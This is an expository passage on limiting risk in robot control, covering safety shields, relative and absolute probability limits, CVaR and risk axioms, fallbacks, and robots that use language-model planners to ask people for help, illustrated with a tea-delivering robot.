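In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone learned to deliver a package without hitting buildings. At each step, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. The researchers varied the shield's limit on the probability of a crash within 20 steps, setting it at 0, 3 or 5 per cent.

Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, which was fairly dangerous and ran close to the buildings. With a limit of 3 or 5 per cent, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way around, which was the longest of the learned routes, and earned a lower final reward. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training, but the drone learned faster and earned more with a limit of 3 or 5 per cent than with a limit of zero or no shield.

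This is only one simulated map, and the ranking by reward depends partly on how heavily the designers penalised crashes. A 3 per cent chance of a crash every 20 steps would be far too high for a robot carrying hot tea. Even so, the experiment shows why the first small increase above zero can be valuable. It gave the drone a much shorter route, while the further increase from 3 to 5 per cent barely changed its path.

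### Relative and absolute limits

A shield that compares actions with the safest one always allows at least that safest action, whereas an absolute limit may rule out every action. Suppose the robot is halfway across a wet floor, where the chance of a scald is 1 in 500 if it stops, 1 in 400 if it goes on and 1 in 300 if it turns back. A limit of 1 in 365,000 forbids all three, but the robot has to do one of them. Jansen and colleagues used a relative limit partly for this reason.

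A relative limit has the drawback of becoming looser as the situation becomes more dangerous. On the wet floor, with *δ* at 0.1, the shield would permit an action with a 1 in 50 chance of scalding the woman. Jansen and colleagues also suggest temporarily lowering *δ* when a robot stops making progress. This would get the robot moving again, but might let it push through a crowd.

If the safest action has no risk, the relative limit becomes the zero-probability rule, because ten times zero is still zero. A robot whose model counts waiting in the kitchen as harmless could never set out with the tea, whatever positive value the designer chose for *δ*. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found that the relative shield permitted no risky choices in their test problems, because every one could be solved without risk.

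They also tried a version that limits the difference, rather than the ratio, between an action's risk and that of the safest action. In a simulated power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, this version blocked no actions, and the program reached the forbidden state with a probability of 47.9 per cent.

A designer can combine the two kinds of limit. The robot stays within an absolute limit whenever some action meets it, and otherwise takes the safest action available, even though it exceeds the limit. This avoids both the deadlock on the wet floor and the 1 in 50 risk.

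### Why checking each step is not enough

A shield can approve every action and still let the total risk exceed the limit, because it assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that takes four steps. At each step it can choose a safe action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the limit for the whole task is also 10 per cent. The shield permits the risky action every time, since the robot could still play safe from then on. If it never does, the chance of disaster is

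1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

They accept this weakness because shields that remember earlier risks are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always keep every robot within the limit without interfering with robots that already meet it. They give a small example of this for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof also applies to the tea robot. Suppose the floor is wet on half of all mornings and the cat is in the hallway on the other half. On every morning, the short cut has a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing a scald and the long way has none. The limit is 1 in 100,000, averaged over all mornings. A robot that takes the short cut only on wet mornings meets the limit exactly, as does one that takes it only when the cat is in the hallway. A robot that takes it every morning has twice the permitted risk. When a robot is about to take the short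 cut on a wet morning, the shield has no information about what that robot would have done if the cat had been in the hallway instead. Permitting the short cut on both kinds of morning lets the third robot exceed the limit, while forbidding it on either kind interferes with a robot that was within the limit.

A shield therefore has to rely on an assumption about the mornings it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield assumes that the robot would have taken the safest actions available on them. It keeps a running total of how far the robot's choices have raised the risk above the safest alternatives, and intervenes when the total reaches the limit. It never blocks a robot that meets the limit, but it may let others exceed it. The "pessimistic" shield assumes the riskiest actions instead. It guarantees that the robot stays within the limit, but in tests it was as restrictive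 as a zero-risk shield.

The designer can also decide in advance which risks to allow, for example the short cut on wet mornings only. Heck and colleagues build shields in this way from records of what a program has tried to do, adding permissions one at a time as long as the worst permitted behaviour still meets the limit. They tested one on a simulated delivery drone whose program ignored safety:

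| Limit on the probability of a crash | Crash probability with the shield | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-risk shield) | 0% | 20.7% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

Without a shield, the drone crashed with a probability of 24 per cent. The shields stayed within their risk limits, but allowing the first few per cent of risk gave the drone little extra freedom. In a simple corridor with a pit, however, raising the limit from 10 to 20 per cent increased the share of permitted actions from about 20 to 97 per cent. How much a robot gains from a looser limit depends heavily on the task, so designers should measure that gain before they debate the limit.

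Like the proofs about stopping distances, all these guarantees hold only if the model of the surroundings is correct.

### When some injuries are worse than others

A limit on the probability of a scald is the same for a reddened wrist and a burn that needs surgery. Suppose gripper A causes a minor scald, as bad as 100 cups of tea are good, on 1 delivery in 100,000. Gripper B scalds on only 1 delivery in 125,000, but the burn is always severe, as bad as 100,000 cups are good. Both meet a limit of 1 in 100,000, and B has the lower probability of a scald, but its expected harm per delivery is 0.8 units, compared with 0.001 for A.

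Expected harm has a limitation of its own, because it can't distinguish frequent small harms from a rare disaster. Suppose gripper C causes 10 units of harm on 1 delivery in 100, and gripper D causes 100,000 units on 1 delivery in a million. Both have an expected harm of 0.1 units. A designer who thinks D is worse can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average harm in the worst cases. The designer chooses a fraction *α* and averages the harm over the worst *α* of all deliveries. With *α* at 1 in 1,000, the results are

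gripper C: 10 units, because more than 1 delivery in 1,000 causes that much harm

gripper D: (1/1,000,000 × 100,000) / (1/1,000) = 100 units

By this measure, D is ten times as bad as C. If *α* is 1, CVaR equals expected harm, and as *α* approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible harm. The designer can limit CVaR instead of the probability of injury, but the verdict then depends on the rarest accidents, about which the manufacturer has the least data.

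*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* offers a way to choose between such measures. Majumdar and Pavone suppose that their imaginary certification agency asks each robot's owner for a deposit to cover whatever the robot may cost. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, and they argue that any sensible measure should satisfy six axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another, whatever happens, needs at least as large a deposit. |
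| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit. |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit. |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits. |
| Comonotone additivity | If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum. |
| Law invariance | Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit. |

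Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six. A popular measure that adds the variance of the costs to their average fails even the first. Suppose one robot's cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another's is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The first robot's cost is never higher, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so the measure rates the second as less risky.

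A limit on probability alone can lead to a much worse mistake. In another of their examples, one robot's actions have a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Another's have a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. Suppose the agency requires that the chance of a cost above 1.99 be at most 30 per cent. The first robot fails because its chance is 60 per cent, while the second passes because its chance is 20 per cent, even though the cost is then 10 billion. CVaR ranks them correctly, since the average cost over the worst 30 per cent of cases is about 2.7 for the first robot and 6.7 billion for the second.

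The axioms suit money better than injuries. Law invariance, for example, means that the deposit doesn't depend on who gets hurt. If the costs and probabilities are equal, a robot that might scald the woman who asked for tea needs the same deposit as one that might scald her grandson, who didn't ask for any. Someone who thinks the boy deserves more protection has to reject the axiom, assign a higher cost to his injuries or give him a separate limit.

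CVaR can also be inconsistent in a task with several steps. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that fails a limit on CVaR at the start but would pass the same limit one step later, whatever happened in between. They recommend calculating the risk one step at a time, backwards from the end of the task. This removes the inconsistency, but they concede that the result is harder to interpret.

### What the robot does instead

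When no useful action meets the limit, everything depends on the fallback. The usual choices have different costs and fail in different circumstances:

| Fallback | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Delay, and cold tea | A legged robot falls, or hard braking tips the cup. |
| Slow down | Longer deliveries | The danger comes from someone else's movement, such as a running child. |
| Back away | Extra space and a second attempt | Someone is behind the robot. |
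| Take the safest action available | Sometimes the whole task | Every available action is dangerous. |
| Ask a person | Time and attention | Nobody answers, or the answer is wrong. |

Switching to a fallback can itself be dangerous. Arul and colleagues point out that a robot which crosses a fixed limit may suddenly have no permitted plan and brake hard. Braking hard could make the tea robot spill the tea, which the limit is meant to prevent. If the estimated risk keeps rising and falling across the limit, the robot may also stop and start repeatedly. A designer can reduce this by using two limits, so that a robot which stops at 1 in 365,000 starts again only when the risk falls below 1 in 500,000.

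Arul and colleagues remove the fixed limit altogether. They build on a planner that divides a path into segments and, in its original form, estimates the probability of a collision in each as

*p* = exp(−*d*²/*σ*²)

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle and *σ* measures the robot's uncertainty about its own position. At 10 centimetres from a wall, with *σ* at 5 centimetres, *p* is about 1.8 per cent. Over three such segments, the chance of no collision is 0.982³, or about 95 per cent. The planner gives progress towards the goal less weight as this chance falls, and gives more weight to a penalty for moving. The robot therefore slows down gradually instead of braking at a boundary.

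The original planner could leave a robot stuck beside a wall, because any movement there incurred the penalty. Arul and colleagues reduce the penalty for moving away from the obstacle, so the robot can back out. They prove that their method avoids collisions only for obstacles that don't move. The method is also a weighing rule, so enough progress can justify more risk, and its formula for *p* is a curve chosen for convenience rather than a measured frequency. The method can make a robot move more smoothly, but it can't be used to show that the risk is below 1 in 365,000.

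### Asking a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a large language model should ask for help. The language model proposes several possible next steps and gives a confidence for each. The software keeps the options that pass a test calibrated on earlier tasks. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

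An instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave is ambiguous when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The woman's request for tea is similarly ambiguous if one cup is fresh from the kettle and another has been cooling for ten minutes. Suppose the model assigns 70 per cent to the fresh cup, 25 per cent to the cooler one and 5 per cent to a cup of coffee, and the cut-off is 15 per cent. Only the two cups of tea are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one she wants.

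The user sets the success rate that the robot must reach when it can ask for help. A 90 per cent success rate does not show how safe the robot is, because its failures may be harmless, such as bringing the wrong biscuit, or dangerous, such as putting metal in a microwave. If the user instead allowed at most 1 dangerous mistake in 100,000 tasks, the robot might ask for help with almost everything.

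*LBAP* (2024) sets two aims for a robot that asks for help: to ask often enough to reach the required success rate, and otherwise to ask as little as possible. It starts from the earlier method and combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. For instance, if the estimate rules out the cooler cup because it is empty, the robot need not ask about it. A better language model should also reduce the number of questions, because it leaves fewer options in doubt.

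Google DeepMind's 2025 work on robot constitutions suggests another trigger. A robot could ask whenever a vision-language model flags an instruction that may break a written rule. Even the best system's outputs in the tests sometimes differed from people's judgments, so such a robot would probably ask some needless questions and fail to ask some necessary ones.

Asking a person before acting makes the robot safer only if the person has information the robot lacks. The woman knows which cup she wants, but she can't judge whether the chance of a spill is 1 in 60,000 or 1 in 600,000. If she says yes to every awkward delivery, the risk is the same as if the robot had not asked. Her answer may still count as consent, though only to her own risk.

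The robot also has to ask early enough. Asking in the kitchen only delays it by a few seconds, but if it asks while holding the cup above her lap, she is at risk while she thinks. She may also not answer, because she is asleep or has taken out her hearing aid. The robot therefore needs a second fallback that requires no answer, such as putting the cup down on the nearest table and moving away.
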